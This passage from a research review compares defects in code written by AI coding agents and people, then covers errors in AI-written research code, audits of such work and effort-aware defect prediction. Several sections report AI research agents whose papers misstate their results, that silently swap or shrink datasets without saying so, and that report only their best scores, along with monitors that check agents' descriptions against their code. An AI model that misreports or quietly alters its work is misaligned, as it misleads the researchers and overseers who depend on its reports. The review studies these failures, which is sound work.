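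This figure isn't adjusted for pull request size or kind of task, and size could explain some of the difference. In an overlapping set of pull requests, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the typical human pull request changed 52 lines, while the typical agent one changed between 61 and 495, depending on the product.

The number of commits in a pull request did predict fixes. When two merged agent pull requests came from the same project and changed the same number of files, the one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. Doubling the commits therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.7, roughly the same as the difference between agents and people. This fits the view that change history matters most. But some pull requests need many commits because the task is hard, and hard tasks may lead to more faults whoever does them. The pattern also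 disappeared when the researchers pooled all the projects, perhaps because Codex pull requests usually have one commit and Codex had the highest rate of fixes, at 5.5%.

For 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes, the same product wrote both the faulty change and the fix. People wrote 27.4% of the fixes, and other agents wrote 3.0%. A fix by the same product may come from a different session, so it is not necessarily a case of an author repairing its own work. The comparison figure for human merges, 89.1%, is the share of fixes made by any person, not just the original author.

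A fix counted only if it touched a file that the original pull request had changed, so the study can miss faults between modules, as the SZZ algorithm can.

### A census with the opposite result

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. As a rough test of quality, they checked who had last changed each file before a person fixed a bug in it. They then divided each agent's share of those last changes by its share of commits. The ratio should be about 1 if an agent's changes are as faulty as everyone else's. It was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, the last two of which are open-source agents.

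The census counted only fixes that people made, and agents often fix agents' code, so this result doesn't show that agents' changes lead to far fewer bugs.

Counting only the fixes made by people reverses the result in *Who Finishes the Job?*. People made about 27% of the fixes to agents' merges and 89% of the fixes to other people's. If only those fixes count, the share of merges that needed fixing falls from 3.68% to about 1.0% for agents, and from 2.34% to about 2.1% for people. The ratio of the agents' share to the people's share falls from 1.6 to about 0.5, which is within the range that the census found. The calculation is approximate, because the shares come from a somewhat larger set of merges and some merges had several fixes.

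The ratio has other weaknesses. People often make several commits in a row to the same file, so the last change before a person's fix tends to be that person's own, even if someone else caused the bug. The archive also lacked 15% to 46% of recent commits, so the last change in the archive was often not the actual last change. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios the weakest evidence in their comparison of code quality.

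They checked their method against ordinary line tracing on 357 pairs of fixes and files, and the two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a person had made the earlier change. This is weak evidence that their method can identify agent changes, because line tracing attributed the earlier change to an agent in only 1.1% of cases, and a rule that always attributed it to a person would have agreed just as often.

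The two studies also looked at different agents. Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in the public dataset on which *Who Finishes the Job?* is based, but the census found only 843 commits with its signature. Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. According to Khosravani and Mockus, projects usually squash each Codex pull request into a single commit that no longer names the agent, while Claude Code commits directly. Only 63 of the merges left in *Who Finishes the Job?* after the 30-day rule came from Claude Code.

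Even for the same agent, pull requests and commits contain different mixes of work. New features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but 21% of its commits, and fixes made up 27% of its pull requests but 46% of its commits. Both studies could therefore be right about different tools doing different tasks.

The results of a smaller study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), fall between them. It compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones, all from Python projects, and traced bugs back to the commits that introduced them. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

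### How measurement changes the answer

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 projects, until somebody changed them or 2025 ended. Agents' lines lasted longer. When every pull request counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, which means that at any moment an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be changed than a person's.

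*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, tested how far such results depend on the method. The researchers ran 88 analyses, varying nine choices such as how to follow a line through later commits. Results were fairly stable for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which usually work under a developer's supervision. Their code lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 analyses, though the difference was significant in only 24.

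The results for Devin, which works more independently, were much less stable. The table compares Devin's code with human code across all projects.

| What the analysis counted | Hazard ratio for Devin |
|---|---|
| Every line equally | 0.90 |
| Every pull request equally | 1.19 |
| Every block of consecutive lines equally | 1.56 |
| Every line equally, without one very large pull request | 1.42 |
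| Every line equally, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 |

Most of this variation comes from a single pull request with 36,537 lines, which is 42% of all the code Devin wrote in the sample. Developers later changed fewer than 5% of those lines. This pull request largely determines the result when an analysis counts lines, but it has the same weight as a ten-line fix when the analysis counts pull requests.

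Requiring eight months of follow-up changed the ratio in the same way, by removing the newer pull requests, including the very large one. When the researchers removed the same pull requests but followed the rest for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, almost the same as with the longer follow-up. The extra time for faults to appear therefore does not explain the change.

The results also depended on the statistical method. Lines in one project tend to change together, for instance when somebody reformats a whole directory. When the analyses treated the lines as hundreds of thousands of independent observations, 15 of 22 found that Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for the correlation between lines in the same project, only three did, about as many as they got by shuffling the author labels at random.

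These results concern any change to a line, and most changes aren't fixes. Deciding which ones are fixes is another source of disagreement. One commit whose message began "fix:" only restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to pass an automatic check. A keyword search classed it as a bug fix, but two of three language models did not.

Such decisions can reverse a finding. Xia and Miller reported, from 182 projects, that agents' code received corrective changes at 1.49 times the human rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data, the ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither ratio was statistically significant. After they corrected the models' labels for known errors, about a quarter of the commits that changed agents' code were bug fixes, the same share as for human code.

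They also reran the comparison in *Who Finishes the Job?*, but counted any later change instead of verified fixes. The odds ratio was 0.86, compared with 1.62 for fixes in the original study. The projects differ, and 0.86 could be due to chance. Both results could also be true, because agents' code could need more fixes but be changed less often overall, for instance if developers extend it less often.

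People could do most of the maintenance on agents' code while agents do most of the repairs. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, people made 87.7% of the commits that later changed agents' code, while in another study the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes. These findings can both hold because the first figure is a share of all later changes and the second is a share of verified fixes.

### File history and the choice of agent

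*Will It Survive?* has some evidence on whether knowing the author adds anything to what a file's size and history already show. The researchers tried to predict which files that agents had worked on would change again. A model that used only a file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't 78% of the time. A model that used the words in the code did so 70% of the time.

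All of these files came from agents' pull requests, so the comparison tested a file's history against its text, not the effect of authorship. A separate analysis is more relevant to auditors because it compared agents' lines with people's. When the researchers adjusted for each file's age, its recent changes, whether the pull request had created it and whether it was a test file, the hazard ratio for agents' lines moved from 0.83 to 0.88. File history explains part of the difference between agents and people, but not all of it. Both results cover changes of any kind, not just fixes, so they support using size and churn only indirectly.

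Which agent wrote the code may matter more than whether an agent or a person wrote it. Kraishan measured how often projects reverted (undid) a change within 90 days. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents were close to people. Agents also differed more from each other than from people in how often their code contained hardcoded passwords or keys.

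The revert figures have two problems. The human pull requests came from 810 projects, but most of the agents' pull requests came from other projects, so the difference in revert rates between Codex and people is partly due to differences between projects. Kraishan also identified reverts by searching the commit history of the file each pull request changed most, and some of the messages found may refer to other changes to that file. This could explain why the human rate is so much higher than in the census, where projects reverted between 0.9% and 1.6% of people's commits.

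Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents here, and the highest rate of verified fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*. Perhaps its faults were usually small enough to repair without undoing the change. But none of these studies assigned tasks at random, so this and other differences between agents may instead come from the tasks people chose to give them.

### A regression that counts sessions

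The public records are poorly suited to testing ownership directly. Researchers could count each agent pull request as one session, but many contain only one commit. For most files, the number of sessions would then be almost the same as the number of changes, so a statistical model could not separate their effects. Researchers would need a company's own provenance records, from projects where some sessions made one change to a module and others made many.

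The unit could be a file on a fixed date. Everything used to predict faults would come from before that date and the fixes from the 180 days after it, much as Graves's team did with the telephone switch. For file i in project p, the model would be

log E(Fᵢ) = aₚ + b₁ log Lᵢ + b₂ log Cᵢ + b₃ log Sᵢ + b₄ Uᵢ + b₅ Uᵢ log Sᵢ

- E(Fᵢ) is the expected number of verified fixes after the date.
- Lᵢ is the length of the file in lines.
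- Cᵢ is its churn, counted as the number of changes.
- Sᵢ is the number of sessions that made those changes.
- Uᵢ is the share of the changes, from 0 to 1, made by sessions that did not have the full specification.
- aₚ allows each project its own general rate of fixes.

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so b₄ measures the harm from missing information in a file that only one session changed. The coefficient b₃ measures the effect of extra sessions when all of them had the full specification. If b₃ were 0.2, doubling the number of sessions would multiply the expected number of fixes by 2 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.15. The last coefficient, b₅, shows whether extra sessions do more harm when some of them lacked the specification.

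| Result, with size and churn in the model | View it favours |
|---|---|
| b₃ is clearly above 0 | Many contributors mean more defects |
| b₃, b₄ and b₅ are all close to 0 | Size and change history matter more |
| b₅ is clearly above 0 | Agents fail where their work must fit together |
| b₄ is clearly above 0, and b₃ and b₅ are close to 0 | Counting agents is not like counting people |

A result should count as "close to 0" only if the data rule out a large effect. Rahman and colleagues had only 31 projects that contained both Devin's code and people's, so within projects they could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more. Because the number of projects limits what a study can detect, 50 projects with 200 files each would be more useful here than two with 5,000 each.

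The researchers must also define "the full specification" in advance. A workable rule is that a session had it if the log shows that the session opened the current descriptions of the module and every interface the module uses before the change. The study must count fixes by both agents and people, and a person should check a sample of them. The researchers should record which model each session used, because a difference between models could otherwise look like an effect of the number of sessions. They should also publish the results for other time windows and without the largest project, so that readers can see whether the findings depend on the choice of window or on a single project.

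Even a careful regression could mislead, because teams may send extra sessions to a module that is already causing trouble.

### A randomised experiment

An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide how many agents work on each module. It's much easier to run with agents than with people, since a fresh session can attempt a task that other sessions have already done.

Each task would be to build a program with four modules and four features, where every feature needs code in every module. The researchers would run each task in four arrangements, with the same model and total number of tokens.

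| Arrangement | Who writes each module | What each agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent writes all four | The full specification |
| Owners | Each of four agents writes one module | The full specification |
| Shared modules | Each of four agents builds one feature, so all four edit every module | The full specification |
| Shared modules, partial information | The same as above | Only the requirements for its own feature |

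The experiment would randomly assign each task's four runs to the arrangements, so that an update to the model or its software partway through couldn't favour one of them. In laboratory studies, pairs of agents usually did worse than one, but these studies mostly scored the code with tests as soon as the agents had finished. In this experiment, inspectors who don't know which arrangement was used would have a fixed amount of time to find and repair faults in each program. They would also record whether each fault was inside one module or between two.

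Both arrangements use four agents with the same information and budget and differ only in who edits what, so more faults in shared modules than in owned ones would support the ownership view. Bird and colleagues' explanation, that people make mistakes in code they don't know well, also predicts that many of the extra faults would be inside modules.

If the owners did worse than the single agent, and most of their extra faults were between modules, the result would support the view that agents fail where their work must fit together. In that case, clear ownership would not have prevented the problem.

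If shared modules instead did as well as owned ones when every agent had the full specification, but worse when agents had only partial information, that would favour the view that counting agents is not like counting people. Every module in the two shared arrangements has four contributors with similar shares, so no ownership measure could be used to distinguish good programs from bad.

If all four arrangements had about the same number of faults, and longer or more frequently changed modules had more faults within each arrangement, size and change history would be a better guide than authorship. Some of the other results could also occur together, for example if dividing the work causes some faults and missing information causes more.

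Giving the team and the single agent the same token budget could favor the single agent. Each of the team's four agents must read the specification and the code, which leaves fewer tokens for writing and testing. A single agent could do better for that reason alone. Repeating some of the tasks with twice the budget would show whether the gap closes when the team has enough tokens.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose a finished program has ten faults on average, with a standard deviation of five, and half of the variance comes from differences between tasks. About 50 tasks, or 200 runs, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two faults between any two arrangements. The result would apply to the model the researchers used, so they would need to repeat at least part of the experiment when a much stronger model came out.

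## Does any of this apply to research code?

The ownership studies count only faults that somebody noticed, and faults in research code often go unnoticed. A script may run only once, to produce one number for a paper. If it prints 90% when the right answer is 80%, nothing crashes and nobody files a report, so the script would look clean in a count of fixes or failures.

An auditor can count the contributors to an analysis script, but the records usually don't include the defects that this count is supposed to predict. The studies of Windows and Eclipse therefore can't show whether the count is useful for research code.

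The fixes that researchers do record are also a biased sample. Researchers usually look for a bug when a new method scores worse than expected, but may just write up the result when it scores better. A statistical model trained on past fixes would therefore learn mostly about bugs that made results look worse, while an auditor has more reason to worry about bugs that made them look better.

A research simulation package with hundreds of users gets bug reports and fixes for years, so the ownership findings should apply to it about as well as to any open-source project. Most research code isn't like that. *scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for finding methodological bugs in scientific Python, describes it as written by scientists who rarely have access to expert code review. The paper treats bugs that give plausible but wrong results as the most dangerous.

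Agents make this kind of mistake too. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that agents erred by writing valid, plausible code that did the wrong thing. When an agent implemented a model from a published description, it tended to copy the description's mistakes. Tests based on the same description would still pass.

### An accuracy that is too high

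Suppose a team of agents is writing a program that predicts which batteries will fail within a year.

1. Session A writes a function that splits the batteries into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, which measures its accuracy. A's tests confirm that no battery is in both sets.
2. Session B writes a function that normalises the data, so that measurements in different units become comparable. For each measurement, it subtracts the smallest value in the table and divides by the range. B's tests confirm that the results run from 0 to 1.
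3. The leader's script loads the table, calls B's function and then calls A's.
4. The program learns from the training set and prints its accuracy on the test set.

Both functions do what the leader asked for. But B's function used the whole table, so the scale on which the program compares batteries depends partly on the test batteries. This is data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches a part of the program that should not have it.

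To see how leakage can raise the accuracy, suppose the program predicts that each new battery will have the same outcome as the most similar battery in the training set. One training battery had a resistance of 20 milliohms, measured 0 hours after charging, and stayed sound. Another had 40 milliohms at 10 hours and failed. A test battery had 22 milliohms at 50 hours and stayed sound. Its resistance is closer to that of the sound training battery, so resistance alone would give the right prediction, and the hours are irrelevant.

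| Source of the scale | Distance to the sound battery | Distance to the failed battery | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set only | 5.00 | 4.10 | Fails (wrong) |
| Whole table | 1.00 | 1.20 | Stays sound (right) |

The hours in the training set have a range of 10, so on that scale the test battery's 50 hours count as five units and outweigh the resistance. In the whole table, the test battery's own reading widens the range to 50, so the hours, which are irrelevant, count for less and the program gets the right answer. In real use, the program would have to judge new batteries on a scale fixed beforehand, and it would get this one wrong. If 10 of 100 test batteries are like this one, and the program is right about 80 of the others on either scale, scaling by the whole table raises the reported accuracy from 80% to 90%.

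Normalisation often does less harm than this. A model that only compares each measurement with a cut-off learned from the training set makes the same predictions on both scales, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the values. The size of the error therefore depends on which model is used, and neither A nor B chose it.

The leader's script makes the two calls in the wrong order, and rerunning it gives 90% again. Like the outdated price that the cache returned, this is an integration failure that doesn't show up in the tests or the ownership shares.

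One agent working alone could make the same mistake, as people often do. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers, across 30 fields, that had data leakage. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in several programs written by two AI systems, which tended to reproduce errors from Kaggle, a website where people share data and code for prediction contests. That was a quick look at a few examples and gives no rate, but it suggests that this error can happen without dividing the work. An agent that wrote both functions would still have had a better chance of noticing it.

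### Error rates in AI-written research

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, from idea to manuscript. Two of the researchers then examined all 117 manuscripts along with their code, logs and result files. The table gives the percentage of papers with each problem.

| Agent and model | Paper doesn't match the results or code | Parts of the plan are missing | Too few experiments |
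|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 18% | 26% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 33% | 82% |

A paper is in the first column if its numbers differ from those in the output files or it describes settings or components that the code doesn't have. The second column covers work that the agent planned or described but didn't do, such as a comparison with an older method. Papers in the third column might rely on one small dataset or one random seed.

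None of these columns counts bugs in the code. If the battery program's log shows 90% and the paper reports 90%, the paper passes, even if a bug produced that figure. The rates also don't separate honest errors from invented results. The first problem, which the researchers call "fabricated results", includes slips such as a setting in the text that differs from the one in the configuration file.

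Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to tell these apart. They reanalysed a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems in the computational and physical sciences. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed its strict integrity check, which required meeting every criterion. The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. For example, a paper might give a standard deviation instead of a mean. A careless but honest researcher makes mistakes like this, but we can't tell from a misplaced number alone how it got there.

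Newer models seem to do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of the 15 problems, while six of the nine agents passed none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and could have favoured its own work. On a sample of 30 submissions, a judge from another company ranked the vendors in the same order but passed twice as many submissions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rate.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested directly for leakage in two older research systems. In some runs they flipped 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that had never seen them should score no more than about 70%. Neither system used the test data for training. But one run reported 71%, and its code showed that the system had evaluated itself on only part of the dataset. In another run, the system had replaced the dataset with one it generated itself, apparently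 to save time. Neither run's paper mentioned the change.

The weakest part of agents' research may be the conclusions rather than the code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents handled every engineering step, including hundreds of experiments. Human experts mainly criticised the agents' conclusions. One expert called a generalisation from limited experiments "a huge leap", and the agents' reviews of their own work mostly raised other points. No measure computed from a file's history would detect weak conclusions like this.

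### How errors combine

*DISCERN* (2026) describes automated research as fragile because an error at one stage can spread to later ones and distort the conclusion. A fault in ordinary software tends to become more visible as it spreads, but in research the later stages may simply produce more wrong numbers.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, develop this worry for research on whether AI systems are safe. They assume the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. The agents produce evidence about the next model, and people or agents combine it into one estimate of the probability that the model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate can be badly wrong for two reasons. Reviewers may miss errors in individual results, and even if every result is sound, whoever combines them may treat results as independent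 when they share an assumption or a method.

Shared code creates the same problem. Suppose ten experiments test an unsafe model, and each has a 10% chance of making it look safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten use the same scoring module, and there is a 5% chance that a bug in it counts unsafe answers as safe, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. This is true whether one session or twenty wrote the module.

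Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with agents, partly because agents tend to make the same mistakes. Training also rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that people miss. And agents produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry. Later experiments eventually expose mistakes in most fields, but a mistake in safety research could go unnoticed until a dangerous model is deployed.

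This argument is about what could happen, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors survive review. They may be too optimistic in giving experiment code as an example of a task whose success is easy to verify. The battery program runs and passes its tests, but the accuracy it reports is wrong. They acknowledge that such tasks contain many judgement calls about details, and whether to normalise before or after splitting the data is one. If experiment code is harder to check than they suppose, their main conclusion becomes stronger.

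Chen, Wen and Kirchner offer a partial reply in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where they argue that automation is comparatively safe when an objective benchmark, instead of a fallible person, decides whether something works. In their system, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to find training methods that reduce a known problem, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small model. Before each training run, a monitor compared the agent's description of its method with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. A separate program then scored the trained model. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

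The reply works for problems that a benchmark can measure, but Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is harder to judge. The benchmark's scoring program is also code, and a bug in it could affect many of the 1,601 methods in the study, whichever agent proposed them. The researchers tried to guard against this by manually inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark.

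Even a perfect scoring program can give a misleading result when agents make many attempts and report the best one. Suppose agents submit 150 equally good methods, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each of 200 test questions right. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of the 150 will typically score about 59%. That is nine points too high, even though no file contains a fault. Chen and colleagues note that their own best scores are biased upwards in this way, which is one reason they also used the hidden benchmark. Luo and colleagues found that both systems they studied tended to report the experiments with the best test scores, even when the training results were weak.

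A check can also pass because it has too little data. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by as much as 12 points, but with only 200 test items, the check couldn't reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers explain this, but a reader who saw only that the methods had passed might conclude that the model's general abilities were unaffected.

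### One agent or a team

No study seems to have compared how often single agents and teams make errors in research code. A few have made related comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues compared their single agents with FARS, a multi-agent research system. An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, FARS's 5.06 and Codex's 4.93. These scores can't settle the question, because the systems differed in more than the number of agents and the researchers inspected code and logs only for the single agents' papers. They also found that the reviewer rewarded plausible writing without checking the experiments behind it.

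*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes to individual agents inside three systems that write research reports. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent's summaries of single documents contained mistakes 3.8% of the time. The rate rose to 62.0% when it summarised all the documents from a search together. This fits the view that errors arise where an agent has to combine separate pieces of work. But the mistakes were in text and citations, not code, and all the agents worked in teams.

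Chen and colleagues also tested their five agents without access to each other's results. The best method then achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 23.3% when the agents shared results. The researchers ran each version only once, and the figures measure success, not errors. By contrast, the survey by Gusev and Bernal Neira cites work in which teams of agents performed worse than their best member.

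Some teams check work when it passes from one agent to another. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes 30 specialist agents that turn a finished research project into a paper. Before an agent builds on another's work, software checks it, for instance by recomputing the paper's numbers from the raw results. This should catch a number that an agent copied wrongly. But in the battery example, the raw result is already 90%, so the check would confirm that number.

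### How well audits find these errors

Auditors do much better when they can see how a result was produced. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to decide whether research by an AI system had a methodological flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference with a newer auditor. The paper describes a research system, also called DiscoveryAgent, that saves every query, report and version of the code. The researchers took 50 claims from one of the system's projects and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. A GPT-5.6 auditor with the full record achieved an F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of 0.965. With only the report, its F1 was 0.268, which is lower than the 0.67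 it would have scored by rejecting every claim, since half of them were false.

They also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and the code, and reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The other four, who also had the project's records and an AI audit agent that could search them, reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched. With only four people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the experiment can't show whether the records or the agent helped more. Some of the other reported problems may have been real errors that nobody had planted.

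In each planted error, the paper misrepresented the code or the logs. Such errors are easier to find than flaws in an analysis that the paper reports accurately. However, an audit agent also found a real leak in one of DiscoveryAgent's projects. It noticed that the system was using stored predictions and traced them to a download of test data in an earlier round. The researchers restored the project to its state before the leak, blocked the download and reran the later rounds.

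Complete records are not enough if the evidence is hard to put together. In a project by a different coding agent, Queen and colleagues removed a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change, although the evidence was in the records, scattered across separate experiments. To find the battery error, an auditor similarly has to connect the order of two calls in one file with what a function does in another.

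Checking that a paper's numbers match its files is easier to automate, but searching the files for each number isn't enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong place. One agent's paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in its files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. The researchers built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with its labels in the files. It certified about a quarter of the numbers, and people agreed with 78 of 85 certifications. Most of the numbers it couldn't certify were also correct, so a failed check is only a reason to look further.

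In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) turned claims into small programs that test them, such as whether one method beats another on every dataset listed. These tests caught all 553 errors the researchers had planted in tables of results, while two language-model judges caught 342 and 319. But the researchers could write such a test and connect it to the evidence for only 54 of 243 claims. Two of the claims that failed exposed errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed.

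Rerunning a paper's code gives limited information about whether something needs fixing. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had an agent check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers. Of the 85 checks that did not succeed, 68 needed no action from the papers' authors, who may, for example, have supplied only a reduced demonstration of a long experiment. In three of the 48 successful checks, the agent still concluded that the authors should explain or fix something.

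*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) comes closest to testing errors like the one in the battery program. In 49 cases, Dong introduced a mismatch between a report, its results file and its log, and an automatic check caught all of them. In another 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three places, and the check caught none. A language model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right answer from the code.

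This is encouraging, but the programs were small and the errors simple, such as a result a thousand times too large. A model can't work out by hand what accuracy a program should reach after learning from thousands of batteries, so it would have to notice the flaw in the method. When Dong planted faults in tables of data, the model found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which the values to be predicted were shuffled. Finding either fault requires comparing many rows. Duplicated rows can also cause leakage if one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

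Repeated readings of scientific code found more faults but also flagged more correct code. Dong used a benchmark of research problems divided into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists, and hid the tests from the auditor. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 62% of the faulty steps and 20% of the correct ones in one reading. After eight readings, it had flagged 73% of the faulty steps and 36% of the correct ones. If 10 steps in 100 are faulty, it would flag about 6 of them and 18 correct steps in one reading, and about 7 and 32 after eight. Some of the steps counted as correct may contain real faults that the benchmark's tests miss.

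Eight readings found only 30% of the faulty functions among ordinary Python functions that had passed the tests visible to the agent that wrote them. Agents usually run their own tests before they finish, so an auditor of their research code may also face mostly faults that those tests didn't catch.

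## Which files should auditors read first?

When an auditor has time to read only a fifth of a project, the best way to judge a rule for choosing files is by how many defects the auditor finds per line read, or per hour. Ownership studies usually report how many defects a file with many contributors has, but that count doesn't account for the extra time it takes to read long files.

In a hypothetical project with 100 files, 20,000 lines and 20 defects, an auditor has time to read 4,000 lines. The eight files with the most contributors have 500 lines each, so reading them would use all of the auditor's time and cover seven of the defects.

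| | Eight most shared files | Whole project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per file | 0.875 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |

The shared files look much worse per file than per line because they are 2.5 times as long as the average file. An auditor who notices every defect would find four on average in 4,000 random lines. Reading the shared files instead would find three more, which is useful but much less than the per-file ratio of 4.4 suggests.

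### Defects per line

Researchers call this way of judging predictions effort-aware defect prediction. Mende and Koschke found in 2010 that some models score reasonably well on the usual measures but do worse than picking modules at random when the measure includes reading effort (cited in Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca, 2025, *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics*).

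A method called FixCache lists the files most likely to have bugs, mainly those that developers have recently fixed or changed. Its inventors reported that 73% to 95% of bug fixes were in files already on the list, which usually held only 10% of the project's files. *BugCache for Inspections* (Rahman, Posnett and colleagues, 2011) tested the method on five open-source projects and found that the listed files' share of the lines of code was two to three times their share of the files. They still had more defects per line than other files, so it made sense to read them first. But ranking files by how many bugs developers had already fixed in them worked about as well.

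The problem is worse for individual changes, because a few are enormous. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) predicted which of more than 250,000 changes in 11 projects would introduce a defect. It assumed that reviewers could read 20% of the changed lines, so reading in random order would cover about 20% of the defective changes. Starting with the changes predicted to be riskiest covered only 5% of the defective changes in open-source projects and 8% in commercial ones, presumably because those changes were also very long.

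They then ranked the changes by predicted risk per line:

priority = chance of a defect / lines to read

A 600-line change with a 60% chance of a defect scores 0.1 per 100 lines, while a 20-line change with a 10% chance scores 0.5, so the reviewer should read the shorter change first. This ranking covered 28% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, averaging 35%. Çarka, Esposito and Falessi later found that dividing predicted risk by size also greatly improves the ranking of modules.

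### Simple rules and trained models

These models learn from past defects, which a new project doesn't have. In 2016, Yang and colleagues reported that sorting changes by a single measure could work better than a trained model. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (Fu and Menzies, 2017) repeated the comparison on the six open-source projects Kamei's team used. Reading 20% of the lines would cover 43% of the defective changes if auditors started with changes to the shortest files, 41% if they started with changes to the most recently changed files, and 32% if they followed Kamei's model.

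However, these were the best two of the twelve measures Yang's team tried. In a typical project, about half of the twelve did worse than the best trained model, and nobody could know which half without some data on past defects. Fu and Menzies used past defects only to pick one of the twelve measures for each project, which covered 42%. None of the twelve measures started with the files that the most developers had changed, so the comparison did not test the ownership view.

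Starting with short files also means that reviewers open more changes and meet more false alarms. In *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, Huang, Xia and Lo (2018) found that reviewers had to open 60% of all the changes to read 20% of the lines, compared with 33% for Kamei's model. They also met an average of 53 false alarms before the first defective change, compared with one for Kamei's model. Huang and colleagues then combined the two ideas in a method that first predicts which changes are defective and then sorts those by risk per line. It covered 47% of the defective changes, and reviewers opened no more changes than with Kamei's model.

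Reading short files can find more defects per line but fewer per hour, because working out what each file does takes time. Suppose the invented project also has 40 files of 100 lines each, which together hold eight defects. That is the same 4,000 lines as the eight shared files, with one more defect. If the auditor reads 400 lines an hour and needs ten minutes to work out what each file does, the eight shared files take 11 hours and 20 minutes. In that time the auditor could read only 27 of the short files and would find about five defects, compared with seven in the shared files.

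Some lines also take longer to understand than others. Lavazza and colleagues cite a study in which code complexity predicted the effort needed to analyse code better than length did. They also show that the same model can score quite differently depending on whether complexity or length is used to estimate effort. An auditor who records the time spent on each file could soon use those times instead of either estimate.

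Most of these results are for code changes, but auditors usually choose files. Huang and colleagues cite a study of files in which simple sorting no longer outperformed models trained on the same project.

An auditor of a new project could use a model trained on other projects, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (2018) compared 26 such methods and found that treating every module as defective was better on average when costs were included. The combined method from Huang and colleagues did better. Even when trained on other projects, it found about half of the defective changes in 20% of the lines. Neither study used code written by agents.

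Newer models have scored higher. *KG-Commit* (2026) covered 65% of defective changes with 20% of the lines, against 63% for an earlier method. It used different projects from Kamei's, so the gap between Kamei's 35% and its 65% doesn't show how much prediction has improved. *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (2023) also warns that most models looked more effective when researchers first proposed them than they really were.

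### The trial at Google and what came after

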